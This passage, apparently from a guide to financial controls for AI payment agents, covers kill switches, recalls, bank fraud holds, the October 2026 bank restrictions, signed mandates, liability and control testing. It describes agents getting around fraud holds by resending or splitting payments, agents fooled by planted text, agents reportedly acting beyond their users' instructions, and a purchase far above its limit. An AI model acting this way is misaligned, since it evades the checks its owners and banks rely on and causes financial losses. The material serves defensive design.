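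The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase. It split the order in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. The second part missed the closing auction, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over, so Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

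The desk had followed the exchange's rule for the order it could see. But the software did not link the two orders, and the trader had not told the desk about them. The release screen should group linked orders, such as the two halves of an options spread, and let a person release both or neither.

It should also show a held invoice next to any copy that the agent has resubmitted.

### When the exchange would not cancel

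On 8 December 2005, a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share in J-Com, a staffing company, for ¥610,000, but instead offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. It was J-Com's first day on the stock market. Staff ignored warnings from Mizuho's own system, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005).

Mizuho's traders noticed the mistake within 85 seconds. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that they tried to cancel the order four times and that the exchange's system rejected every attempt.

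The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors and Concerned Parties* explains why. The exchange does not let a newly listed share trade too far from its first price, which for J-Com was ¥672,000. After the first trades, the system raised the rest of Mizuho's ¥1 order to ¥572,000, the lowest price allowed. A fault meant that nobody could cancel an order adjusted this way while buyers were still trading against it. At ¥572,000 a share, the full order was worth about ¥349 billion.

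The fault affected cancellation only in these unusual conditions, so the exchange could have cancelled ordinary orders for years without finding it. A very large mistaken order was likely to create those conditions. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the wrong price in its cancellation requests, but later admitted the fault and apologised.

Mizuho sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion. In 2009 a court put 70% of the blame on the exchange and awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion plus late-payment charges, according to InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange*. The Tokyo High Court upheld the award in 2013, and the presiding judge said the exchange was responsible for failing to suspend trading promptly, according to The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013). The exchange could still have halted trading in J-Com when its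 cancellation software failed.

Anyone stopping an agent's transactions needs a second way to reach the bank, such as its out-of-hours number, in case the bank's website rejects the cancellation.

The payment program should also treat a transaction as live until the bank or exchange confirms the cancellation. Suppose the agent sends $48,000 to an old account number, asks the bank to cancel the payment, and immediately pays the correct account. If the cancellation fails, the company has paid $96,000. The program can prevent this by holding the second payment until the bank confirms that it has cancelled the first.

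### Stopping without asking first

In May 2021, a stock exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second in a single stock. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a technology support team asked a trading desk for approval to cancel the original order, and finished cancelling it at 2:45. By then Citigroup's software had generated more than a million orders.

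The approval may have taken only a small part of those 18 minutes, but at 600 orders a second, every minute added 36,000. The support team could have cancelled first and told the desk afterwards. If the orders had been genuine, the desk could have sent them again at the current price.

Some staff who have the power to stop a transaction will hesitate to use it because they fear blame if the transaction turns out to be genuine. The company can state in its written procedure that it won't criticize anyone for stopping a transaction in good faith, but managers must then keep to that after an expensive false alarm.

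### Recalling a payment

A company can stop a payment that has not yet left its bank. Once the bank has sent the payment, the company can usually only ask for the money back. Its bank passes the request to the recipient's bank, which may be able to freeze the money if it is still in the account, but usually needs the recipient's agreement to return it.

Recalls therefore work best for honest mistakes. If the agent pays the castings supplier twice, the supplier has good reason to return the second $48,000 or credit it against the next invoice. A fraudster will refuse, and will probably have moved the money before anyone asks.

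Suppose a fraudster moves half of the stolen money remaining in an account every two hours, and the receiving bank freezes the rest as soon as it gets the recall request. If the request arrives t hours after a $48,000 payment, the bank freezes $48,000 × 0.5^(t/2).

| Time until the freeze | Money left to recover |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | About $33,900 |
| 6 hours | $6,000 |
| 24 hours | About $12 |

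The two-hour figure is invented, and a real fraudster may empty the account in minutes. If the agent pays the fraudster at 6 p.m. on Friday and either bank handles recalls only on working days, the money will be gone by Monday morning. Holidays make this worse for payments abroad, because the recipient's bank may be closed on a day when the manufacturer and its own bank are open.

The company should ask its bank which recalls it handles at night and how to request one. The payment program can store the bank's reference number with every payment so the clerk doesn't have to search for it. If the receiving bank hasn't answered within an hour, the company's bank should phone it.

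The company can also make the agent's limits depend on whether a recall is possible. For example, it might let the agent pay new recipients only while both banks' recall teams are at work. Payments to established suppliers could continue overnight, since those suppliers will probably return a mistaken payment.

### Measuring how well overrides work

Four measures, taken every month, can show whether people are using both powers well.

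The **override rate** is the share of blocked transactions that staff release. A rate near 100% could mean that the limits are too tight, or that reviewers are releasing transactions without reading the details.

The **time from alert to decision** should run from the first automatic alert. At Citigroup, the trader cancelled about three and a half minutes after seeing that something was wrong, but nearly 14 minutes after the first alerts. The longer figure includes the delay from the monitoring failure.

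Measuring the **share of releases later judged wrong** requires someone other than the original reviewer to check a sample. The sample should include releases that did no harm, because the reviewer may have been careless even when the payment was genuine. It should also include refusals, because a reviewer who refuses everything never makes a wrong release but may be holding up many genuine payments.

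A company should measure the **success rate of recalls** by value as well as by number. If it recovers nine payments of $100 each but fails to recover one of $50,000, its success rate is 90% by number but less than 2% by value.

The table gives one month's results for an invented company. Its staff checked every release afterwards.

| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
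| Transactions blocked | 400 | 100 |
| Released | 320 (80%) | 95 (95%) |
| Median time from alert to decision | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Releases later judged wrong | 4 (1.3%) | 8 (8.4%) |
| Recalls that recovered any money | 7 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Money recovered | $42,000 of $60,000 (70%) | $2,000 of $80,000 (2.5%) |

Two-thirds of the month's wrong releases happened outside working hours, when staff made less than a quarter of all releases. The overall error rate of about 3% might not worry anyone because it doesn't show this difference. Together with the 95% override rate and more frequent mistakes, the short decision time suggests that on-call staff are approving requests so they can go back to sleep, although on its own it would look like good performance.

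The company could let staff release only urgent payments at night and leave the rest until morning. Suppose all 95 night-time releases could have waited, each delay to a genuine payment costs $50, and each bad payment loses $10,000. Delaying the 87 genuine payments would cost $4,350. If the morning staff caught six of the eight bad ones, the company would avoid $60,000 in losses, minus any small amount it might have recovered through recalls.

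## Fitting agents into controls built for people

A company can build limits, delays and stops around its own agent, but the agent's payments still have to pass the bank's checks. Banks designed most of these checks for a customer who types a password, notices a warning and remembers what she bought. Some of them obstruct an agent that is working correctly, and others let a faulty agent through because it looks like the customer.

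### What each control expects of a person

When a customer starts an electronic payment, banks in the UK and EU must generally check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent cannot supply these in the ordinary way, as Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out, so some customers give it their password. The bank then has no separate record of what the agent did, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). American Banker reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

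Freshfields describes a better arrangement, in which the customer proves her identity once and the agent receives a token limited in time and scope. No current UK or EU rule explicitly covers authentication that a person didn't start, so firms may have to ask their regulators whether this arrangement is enough.

A company's two-signature rule for cheques may not cover its online payments, even if the company assumes it does. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) waives the rule for electronic transfers, so one authorised login is enough. If the company's agent has that login, it can make payments without anyone else's approval.

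Fraud-scoring software compares each payment with the customer's habits, such as her usual device, hours and payees. An agent on her own phone inherits her good score, so the software may not flag its payment to a fraudster. It may also flag a rent payment as fraud because the agent making it runs in a distant data centre. Freshfields suggests giving the software the agent's identity, its past transactions and the customer's original instruction. The instruction should reach the bank from the customer's device, since a manipulated agent could supply a false one.

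Transaction-rate rules flag a burst of payments as a sign of a stolen login. If the manufacturer's agent pays 40 approved invoices in 20 seconds, a job that used to take a clerk all morning, it trips the rule even though the payments are genuine. Raising the limit for every customer would help thieves. The bank could instead set a separate limit for the agent, or the manufacturer could send the 40 payments as one batch with a stated number and total.

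Agents may also misunderstand daily cut-off times. Wells Fargo generally posts a transfer the same day only if the customer completes it before the cut-off on a business day. A clerk knows that a payment entered on Friday evening may not move until Monday, but an agent may treat "accepted" as "paid" and tell the castings supplier that its money has arrived. Or it may see an unchanged balance and pay again. The bank's reply should therefore include the date the payment will go out.

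Accountants reconciling payments ask a colleague about any line on the bank statement that they can't match to an invoice. But an agent can make hundreds of small purchases that no colleague knows about. The bank may not be able to help either, because it can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Each payment therefore needs a reference that links the bank's record to the instruction and the tool call.

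Refund and dispute rights work best for a customer who can truthfully report that she didn't make a payment. When an agent makes the payment, the login and device are hers, and her complaint is that she didn't ask for that purchase. A correct password is evidence only that the bank has the right person. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, who spoke alongside Ward, said a bank must confirm this and three other things: that it has the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did.

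### A payment that times out

On Friday at 10 a.m., the manufacturer's agent sends the $48,000 castings payment. Thirty seconds later the payment tool reports a timeout. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. A clerk would probably check the account or phone the bank, but an agent whose task is to pay the invoice may send the payment again without checking.

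Checking the account first doesn't always help. At Wells Fargo, the history of some accounts may show activity only up to the close of the previous business day, so the agent could miss a payment made since then and wrongly conclude that the payment had failed.

To the bank, two orders for $48,000 to one supplier could be a mistake or two genuine invoices. A unique transaction identifier lets it tell them apart:

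1. The payment program creates an identifier for this invoice payment and stores it before sending anything.
2. The bank records the identifier in the same step in which it accepts the payment.
3. After the timeout, the program resends the payment with the same identifier.
4. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again. If it is still processing the payment, it replies that the payment is pending. If it never received the first request, it treats the second as new.
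5. If the identifier matches but the amount or account number differs, the bank rejects the request.

The savings can be large even if timeouts are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 50 time out, but the bank had already paid 30 of them. Retrying all 50 without identifiers would duplicate those 30. If the duplicates averaged $2,000 each, the company would have to recover $60,000 a month from its suppliers.

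The language model should not create the payment's identifier, because it may make a new one for each attempt, and the bank would then treat a retry as a separate payment. A program can build the identifier from the supplier's number, the invoice number and, for invoices paid in instalments, the instalment number. The bank also has to keep identifiers for longer than anyone might keep retrying. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a payment sent on Friday and retried on Monday goes through as a new payment.

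An identifier prevents duplicate payments only at the bank that recorded it. If the agent gives up on one bank and pays from an account at another, the second bank cannot recognise the duplicate. The manufacturer's own program should mark the invoice "outcome unknown" and refuse to pay it by any route until the first bank confirms what happened.

### A fraud hold that the agent reads as an error

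Suppose instead that the bank receives the payment and its fraud software holds it for review. Banks have reason to keep their error messages vague, because details would teach fraudsters how to avoid the rule, so the agent receives only "payment could not be completed". A person would see the bank's text message and call the bank, but the agent has an unpaid invoice and an error, so it may try to get round the error.

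The agent might send the $48,000 again with a new identifier, because the first attempt seems to have failed, and then try two payments of $24,000. These retries increasingly match the patterns that fraud software flags as theft, and the bank may freeze the whole account, including the wages due that afternoon. If an analyst later decides that the customer is genuine and releases all the queued payments, the supplier receives $144,000.

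The bank can prevent this with a more precise reply. The reply must state the payment's status and what the agent must not do, but it need not reveal why the bank held the payment. For the castings invoice, the reply could contain these fields.

| Field | Content | What the manufacturer's program does |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Held for review. Not paid and not rejected | Keeps the $48,000 reserved |
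| References | The company's identifier and the bank's own | Attaches the hold to the invoice |
| New attempts | Not allowed, whether whole, in parts or from another account | Refuses any further payment of this invoice |
| Who must act | The finance manager, in the bank's app or on its published number | Alerts her and blocks the agent from answering for her |
| Next step | The bank decides by 4 p.m., and rejects the payment if nobody responds | Checks the status at 4 p.m. without sending a payment |
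| Message for the user | "The bank is reviewing this payment. Please contact us." | Shows it unchanged |

The payment program has to enforce the ban on new attempts, as it does spending limits. The bank should also contact the finance manager directly. Where the law forbids a bank to reveal that it suspects money laundering, the bank can still stop the agent with the status "held for review", which gives no reason. ISO 20022, a standard for payment messages that many banks use, has different codes for pending and rejected payments, so a bank mainly has to pass that distinction on to the customer's software.

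### The restrictions of October 2026

In October 2026, several large US banks and brokers restricted outside agents. The immediate trigger seems to have been Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched several weeks earlier. Five firms have described their positions publicly.

| Firm | Position | What an outside agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Chief executive Jamie Dimon said on 13 October that outside agents may not act in customer accounts | Read data such as balances through open-banking providers |
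| Bank of America | Chief executive Brian Moynihan said on 14 October that a person should authorise money leaving an account | Read balances through authorised connectors |
| Charles Schwab | Chief executive Rick Wurster said on 16 October that the broker blocks unauthorised agents | Read balances and do research, once a planned connection is ready |
| Citigroup | Stated on 16 October that outside agents may not log in or transact on its platforms | Read limited data through certain open-banking providers |
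| Wells Fargo | Published new terms, effective 24 November, with no outright block | Act at the customer's own risk, unless the bank blocks the agent |

Open-banking providers are firms that fetch account data through a connection the bank approves. Most of these details come from National Law Review. Moynihan's remarks come from IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, and the information about Bank of America's connectors comes from PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

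The more alarming claims come from unnamed sources. On 22 October, Axios reported that some agents inside customer accounts had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centres. Two unnamed people then confirmed the restrictions to Reuters, but not the independent behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* makes this distinction in its text but not in its headline. Reports of Morgan Stanley's block also come from unnamed sources, and the bank's spokesperson said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

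In many of the cases, customers had given the agent their login details. An industry source told Reuters that such access is not automatically "unauthorised" and that banks typically spot and block it, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. No report established widespread unauthorised transfers or confirmed a customer's loss. The only published count, reported by National Law Review, is 10 to 20 blocks a week at Schwab. Wurster said this was "not many", in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. The count excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

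Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle money to products that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security problem is still real, because a bank that can't tell an agent from its customer can't limit or stop the agent without also restricting the customer.

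In November, the dispute moved from access to responsibility. Citigroup changed its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do, and PNC and Citizens made similar changes, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Chase's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 3 December, New York's banking regulator opened an inquiry into how firms use agents in consumer finance and signalled that new safeguards might follow, according to Hill's *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (2026).

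### Blocking, read-only access or a separate login

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argues that agents should not yet have access to accounts at all. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes a post in which the institute warned that planted text could lead an agent to empty an account. The investor David Sacks argues instead that banks should support agents that act on their customers' instructions. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he accepts read-only access as an interim step and points to American Express, which lets Muse users grant, limit and revoke access.

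| | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Payments by any agent the bank recognises | An agent with the customer's password may pass as the customer |
| Read-only access | Payments through that connection | The agent can leak account data or persuade the customer to make a bad payment |
| Separate agent login | Payments beyond the agent's own limits | The agent can still make bad payments within them |

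Read-only access suits a budgeting tool, but the manufacturer's agent couldn't pay invoices with it. This access can also last longer than it is needed. Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* lists six months, one year and "always" as the periods for which Chase customers can agree to share data. A customer who chooses "always" may forget that the agent can still see her balances.

Giving the agent a separate login is the most effective fix for the controls described above. The bank would know which payments came from the agent, could apply different rate limits and fraud scores to them, and could cut the agent off without freezing the customer's account. Wells Fargo already lets a customer appoint a human delegate with a separate username and password, and choose whether the delegate may only view the account or also make transactions. Ward notes that corporate treasury systems already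 give software limited, logged authority to move money. The manufacturer may therefore get a proper agent login well before a household does.

Even with a separate login for her agent, a customer can still share her own password with it. The bank therefore still needs to detect agents that log in with customers' passwords, and it has to make the separate login useful enough that customers don't look for a way around it.

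### What a signed mandate proves

A bank can enforce a customer's limits only if it receives them in a form it can check. Several instant payment systems already allow this for regular charges. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* describes how UPI Autopay in India, PayTo in Australia and Pix Automático in Brazil let a customer specify how much a third party can charge, how often, and who receives the money. An agent that is still looking for a seller can't name the recipient in advance, so agent payment protocols have to allow broader permissions.

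Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version uses three signed records, called mandates. Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets by Friday for at most $200.

1. If she won't be present for the purchase, she signs an intent mandate with these conditions.
2. When the agent finds tickets, the seller signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If the customer is present, she signs this one herself.
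3. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

The card networks' schemes focus on identifying the agent and protecting the card number. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts payments only from approved agents. According to Freshfields, the networks replace the card number with a single-purpose token, and the customer can set spending controls on it.

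A valid signature proves that someone with the right key approved this exact data and that nobody has changed it since. If the agent presents a $2,000 charge under the $200 mandate, the bank can see the mismatch and refuse. In a dispute, the signed mandate would also be better evidence of what the customer wanted than her memory or the agent's account of the conversation.

But a signature doesn't show that the customer understood what she signed, or that the agent chose well. Planted text on a website could lead the agent to buy $195 tickets from a fraudulent seller. The price would be within the limit, the seller would sign its own cart, and every signature would be valid. The deposit into a fake bridge in the *Proof-Gated Signing* experiment could also have carried a valid signature.

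A bank may also be unable to check some of the customer's conditions. It can compare $195 with $200, but it can't tell whether the seats are "good", and it may not see which seats they are. It also can't tell from the signature whether anyone has used the mandate before. If the agent buys from two sellers at the same moment for $195 each, both purchases satisfy the mandate. Someone, most naturally the bank that issued the card, has to record each use and refuse the second.

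### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer tells her agent to book a flight for under $400, and it books one for $1,900. She authorised the agent but not the purchase, and payment rules are mostly written for cases where the customer authorised both or neither.

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers from a bank account, including by debit card. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that this protection may not apply when agents are involved. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, a consumer who gives someone her card or login is fully liable for transfers that exceed the authority she gave, until she notifies the bank that this person may no longer use it. If this rule applies to agents, she pays the $1,900. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*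 also describes a refund as highly unlikely, though that is a journalist's view of the law.

A court could read it differently. The rule concerns access given to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. The agent is neither, although the company that provides it is an organisation. The customer's case is stronger if an attacker hijacked the agent, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. It isn't clear whether planting text for an agent to read counts as obtaining access.

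The banks' new terms don't settle these questions. Chase's terms treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, but consumers cannot sign away their protections under the Act. If a court found a transfer legally unauthorised, the contract would not change that. Lawyers expect litigation over such questions, according to *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026).

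US law lets the customer dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived or were not what the seller agreed to supply, but with a debit card she may have to rely on the card network's own rules. Neither the law nor those rules help much if the airline delivers exactly the $1,900 ticket the agent ordered.

The manufacturer has less protection than either cardholder, because the Act covers only consumers. US state commercial law generally lets a bank treat a company's payment order as authorised if the order passed a reasonable security procedure that the bank and the company had agreed on. If the agent used valid credentials, the manufacturer usually bears the loss.

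Under UK and EU rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank must refund it, and a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent. But a customer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can be liable for the whole loss. The flight case therefore depends on whether the customer's consent to the agent covered a $1,900 ticket, and perhaps on whether giving it her password was gross negligence. Her case would be much stronger if she had used an approved token with a $400 limit and the bank had ignored the limit.

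Without guidance from regulators, Freshfields draws a comparison with the UK's rules for reimbursing people whom fraudsters trick into paying. Under those rules, the sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, up to £85,000. If regulators extended the rules to agents, banks could face large claims, since an agent can make many payments quickly. The comparison fits an agent that pays a forged invoice better than one that buys an overpriced flight, because the flight purchase involves no deception.

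There is no agreement on who should bear the loss. A New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also opposed liability exemptions for AI companies, but a nominee for a senior post in his department declined to take a position on unauthorised transfers by agents, FedScoop reports. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers.

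A signed mandate would make it easier to tell who is responsible in some of these disputes. The bank should have refused any payment above the signed limit. If a payment was within the limit but foolish, the dispute is between the customer and the agent's provider, whose terms may leave the risk with the customer, as Robinhood's do.

A US customer who stops using an agent should notify her bank as well as disconnect the agent in the agent's app. Under the commentary on Regulation E, she is liable for someone who exceeds their authority until she notifies the bank, and the bank doesn't learn about a change she makes only in the app. She should also change any password she shared. National Law Review advises banks to train staff to record the agent's name and provider when a customer calls, and to be ready to replace her credentials on request.

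## Testing for silent and shared failures

The manufacturer now has three controls that could stop a forged invoice: a pause threshold, a check on the supplier's bank details, and a finance manager who approves large payments. If each control misses one bad payment in ten, the chance that all three miss the same one is one in 1,000, but only if they fail independently. The manufacturer also has to know how often each control fails, which is hard to tell if one can stop working without raising an alarm.

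### What three layers are worth

Suppose three controls each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a broken data feed. This shared cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. Each control also fails independently 9% of the time, and all three of these independent failures coincide 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%, of the time. In total, all three controls fail together about 1.07% of the time, or one time in 93. Two fully independent controls with the same 10% failure rate would fail together slightly less often, one time in 100.

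Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the model to 1975 and note that it assumes a shared cause disables every control. If the broken feed disables only two of the three, the third may still catch the payment, and the estimate of one in 93 is too pessimistic. If the controls fail closed, a shared fault causes no fraud losses.

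The table applies the same calculation to other fractions. Each control still fails one time in ten.

| Failures with a shared cause | Three controls all fail | Four controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 508 | 1 in 912 |
| 5% | 1 in 171 | 1 in 197 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 30% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 33 |

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a fourth control adds almost no protection, but halving that fraction to 5% nearly doubles the protection from the existing controls.

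The right fraction of shared failures to assume for payment controls is uncertain. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, includes a checklist that gives 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices they trigger, such as valves. An older checklist goes up to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that the standard's scores seem arbitrary. Both checklists cover industrial equipment, and payment controls that rely on the same language model or supplier record could easily share a larger fraction of their failures.

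### Finding what the controls share

The company can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything each control needs to work, including data, logins, servers and people. If an item appears under two controls, its failure could disable both.

| What the controls share | How one fault disables several | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One data feed | Every amount arrives as zero, so the payment threshold and the daily cap both let it through | Have one control read the amount from the payment message itself |
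| One credential store | The store goes down, and neither the bank-details check nor the kill switch can log in | Keep the kill switch's credential somewhere else |
| One model | The same planted text fools the agent and the agent that checks its work | Replace one of them with a fixed program |
| One alert inbox | The mailbox is full or nobody reads it, so every control's warnings go unseen | Send urgent alerts by phone as well |

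Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several controls to that cause. If several controls use the same credential store and a full disk brings it down, the full disk is the root cause and the shared store is the coupling factor. Giving the kill switch its own credential store protects it from that fault and from unforeseen faults in the shared store, whereas a larger disk prevents only the one fault.

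One person's mistake can also make several safeguards fail together. Suppose one employee sets all three of an agent's spending limits and thinks the software counts in cents when it counts in dollars. She enters 2,500,000 for a $25,000 limit and makes the same mistake with the other two, so every limit is 100 times too high. A second person who works out the limits separately would probably notice the error.

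Separation means that staff have to maintain two feeds or two kinds of software, and they may make more mistakes. It is most worthwhile for the kill switch, which the company needs when the other controls have already failed.

### Faults that stay hidden until someone needs the control

A kill switch can break in January without anyone noticing until the company needs it in November. Safety engineers call this a dormant fault, and they estimate its effect with a standard approximation:

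Average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose a switch breaks once every five years and staff test it yearly. A fault can start at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or six months. The switch is therefore broken for six months in every five years, and the chance that it won't work when staff need it is 10% (0.2 failures a year × 1 year between tests ÷ 2).

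| Test interval | Share of time the switch doesn't work |
|---|---|
| One year | 10% |
| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

The formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* assumes that the failure rate is constant, that each test finds every fault and leaves the control as good as new, and that repairs take no time. None of these assumptions is quite true of software that controls an agent.

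Software often breaks when someone changes it, as the threshold program did when an update renamed the "amount" field. If that happens the day after a yearly test, the fault stays hidden for almost a year. The company should therefore test after every change as well as on fixed dates. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that trading firms consider retesting when they change a threshold, the kill switch, an alert trigger or a data feed, or retrain a model. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

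Incomplete tests can matter even more. Suppose the monthly test finds 85% of the switch's faults, and the other 15% remain until the company rebuilds the switch after five years. The switch then doesn't work about 8% of the time, since 0.2 × (0.85 × 1/12 + 0.15 × 5) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.08. That is ten times the figure for a perfect monthly test and only slightly below the figure for a perfect yearly one.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop on the industrial safety standard, considers a system that closes valves when pressure gets too high. With perfect yearly tests, the system would fail about one in every 777 times it was needed. A more cautious allowance for shared causes among the sensors raised the failure rate to one in 717, and allowing for tests that miss some faults raised it to one in 295. One valve test confirmed that the valve closed but not that it sealed. A company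 makes a similar mistake if it checks that the kill switch blocks new payments but not that it cancels scheduled ones.

If fixing the switch takes a week, the agent runs without that protection for about another 0.4% of the time, unless the company pauses the agent until the repair is finished.

The formula also assumes that the company is no more likely to need the switch when it is broken than when it works. An attacker who knows the switch is broken may attack then, so the company should keep a test failure confidential until it has fixed the fault.

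### Why tests should fall on different days

Suppose all three of the manufacturer's controls are programs that break once every five years, with no shared causes, and staff test them all on the same day each year. Each is out of action 10% of the time. All three are out together about one time in 500, rather than the one in 1,000 that multiplying the individual figures again gives, because undiscovered faults build up in all three as the test day approaches.

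The chance that all three break in the same year is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, calculate that the third fault then lasts a quarter of the test interval on average. So all three are out of action together for about a quarter of 0.8% of the time, which is 0.2%, or one in 500.

If staff instead test a different control every four months, so that each still gets one test a year, the figure improves to about one in 1,500. They also find a fault that affects all three at the first of those tests, as long as they then check the other two immediately.

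### How often to test

The right interval between tests depends on how much a failure would cost. Suppose the company needs its kill switch once every two years, and a broken switch would add $200,000 to the loss. With yearly tests, the switch has a 10% chance of being broken when needed, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 10% × $200,000, or $10,000 a year. Monthly tests reduce this to about $830. The 11 extra tests save about $9,200 a year, so they are worth doing if each costs less than about $830.

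Going from monthly to weekly tests saves only another $640 a year, or $16 for each extra test. That would not cover a person's time, but it might cover an automated test.

Companies rarely know their controls' failure rates at first, but test records can provide a rough estimate. If a company tests ten controls every month for a year and finds two faults, the estimated rate is two faults per ten control-years, or one per control every five years. With only two faults, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

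### A test programme

The manufacturer could use the first three tests and the last two unchanged. The kill-switch test is written for a trading agent, so the manufacturer would replace resting orders with scheduled payments.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of silent failure | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $25,001 with the agent's login to another account the company owns | The program holds the payment and alerts the approver | The bank receives the payment, or the program holds it but no alert arrives | The request, the time of the alert and the bank's list of payments |
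| Cut the data feed | Checks that need the feed hold payments and report missing data | Payments continue with a zero or yesterday's value in the missing field | The values each check used and the payments it passed |
| Let one control's credential expire | That control reports the problem and holds payments, and the others keep working | Payments skip the check, or a second control stops too | Login errors and the status of every control |
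| Trigger the kill switch with orders resting | The program refuses new orders, and the broker confirms every cancellation | The company's screen shows "cancelled" but the broker still lists an order | The broker's list of orders before and after, with times |
| Call the override contact at 3 a.m. | Someone with authority answers within ten minutes, logs in and can stop the agent | The number is out of date, nobody answers, or the login has expired | The times of the call, the answer and the login |
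| Restore service | The agent stays off until a named person restarts it with the correct limits | Limits return to default values, alerts stay muted, or all held payments go out at once | The settings before and after, and a comparison of paid invoices with bank records |

The over-limit payment must take the same route as the agent's real payments. If staff send it from an administrator's account, or the program recognises it as a test, they learn little about what would happen to a real payment. Sending it to the company's own account avoids losing money if the block fails. Staff should also try two payments of $24,000 in a row, because an agent may split a payment that the program has blocked. Under ESMA's briefing, trading firms should similarly check an order's total size as well as the size of its parts.

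Staff should freeze the data feed as well as cut it. A missing price may trigger an error, but a price that stopped updating an hour ago still looks like a valid number.

The kill-switch test should use a resting order that the customer would be happy to have filled, such as an order to buy one share slightly below the current price. The agent should be running during the test, since it may try to replace the cancelled order.

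The person on call shouldn't know the date of the night-time test. The test should include a full login, because someone who answers promptly but can't reach the controls is no help. The company should also call the bank's out-of-hours number and ask what the bank could stop at that hour.

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, argues in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a kill switch nobody has tested in live use isn't a control. But a live test can interrupt real payments, so staff should run each test on a copy of the system first. They should then repeat it on the live system, because the copy may have different credentials and connections. The live test should take place at a quiet time, with the finance manager ready to make urgent payments by hand.

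Someone who didn't build the control should judge the test results, using the bank's or broker's records where possible. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping complete records of what agents do, in a form that reveals tampering. The agent should not be able to edit the test records.

If a control fails a test, it may have been broken since the last test it passed. Staff should check every payment made between the two tests, starting with the largest and those to new payees.

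### Noticing that a control has gone quiet

With monthly tests, a fault can still stay hidden for up to a month. Automatic monitoring can shorten that time, but many monitoring programs check only whether a program is running, and the threshold program with the renamed field would pass that check.

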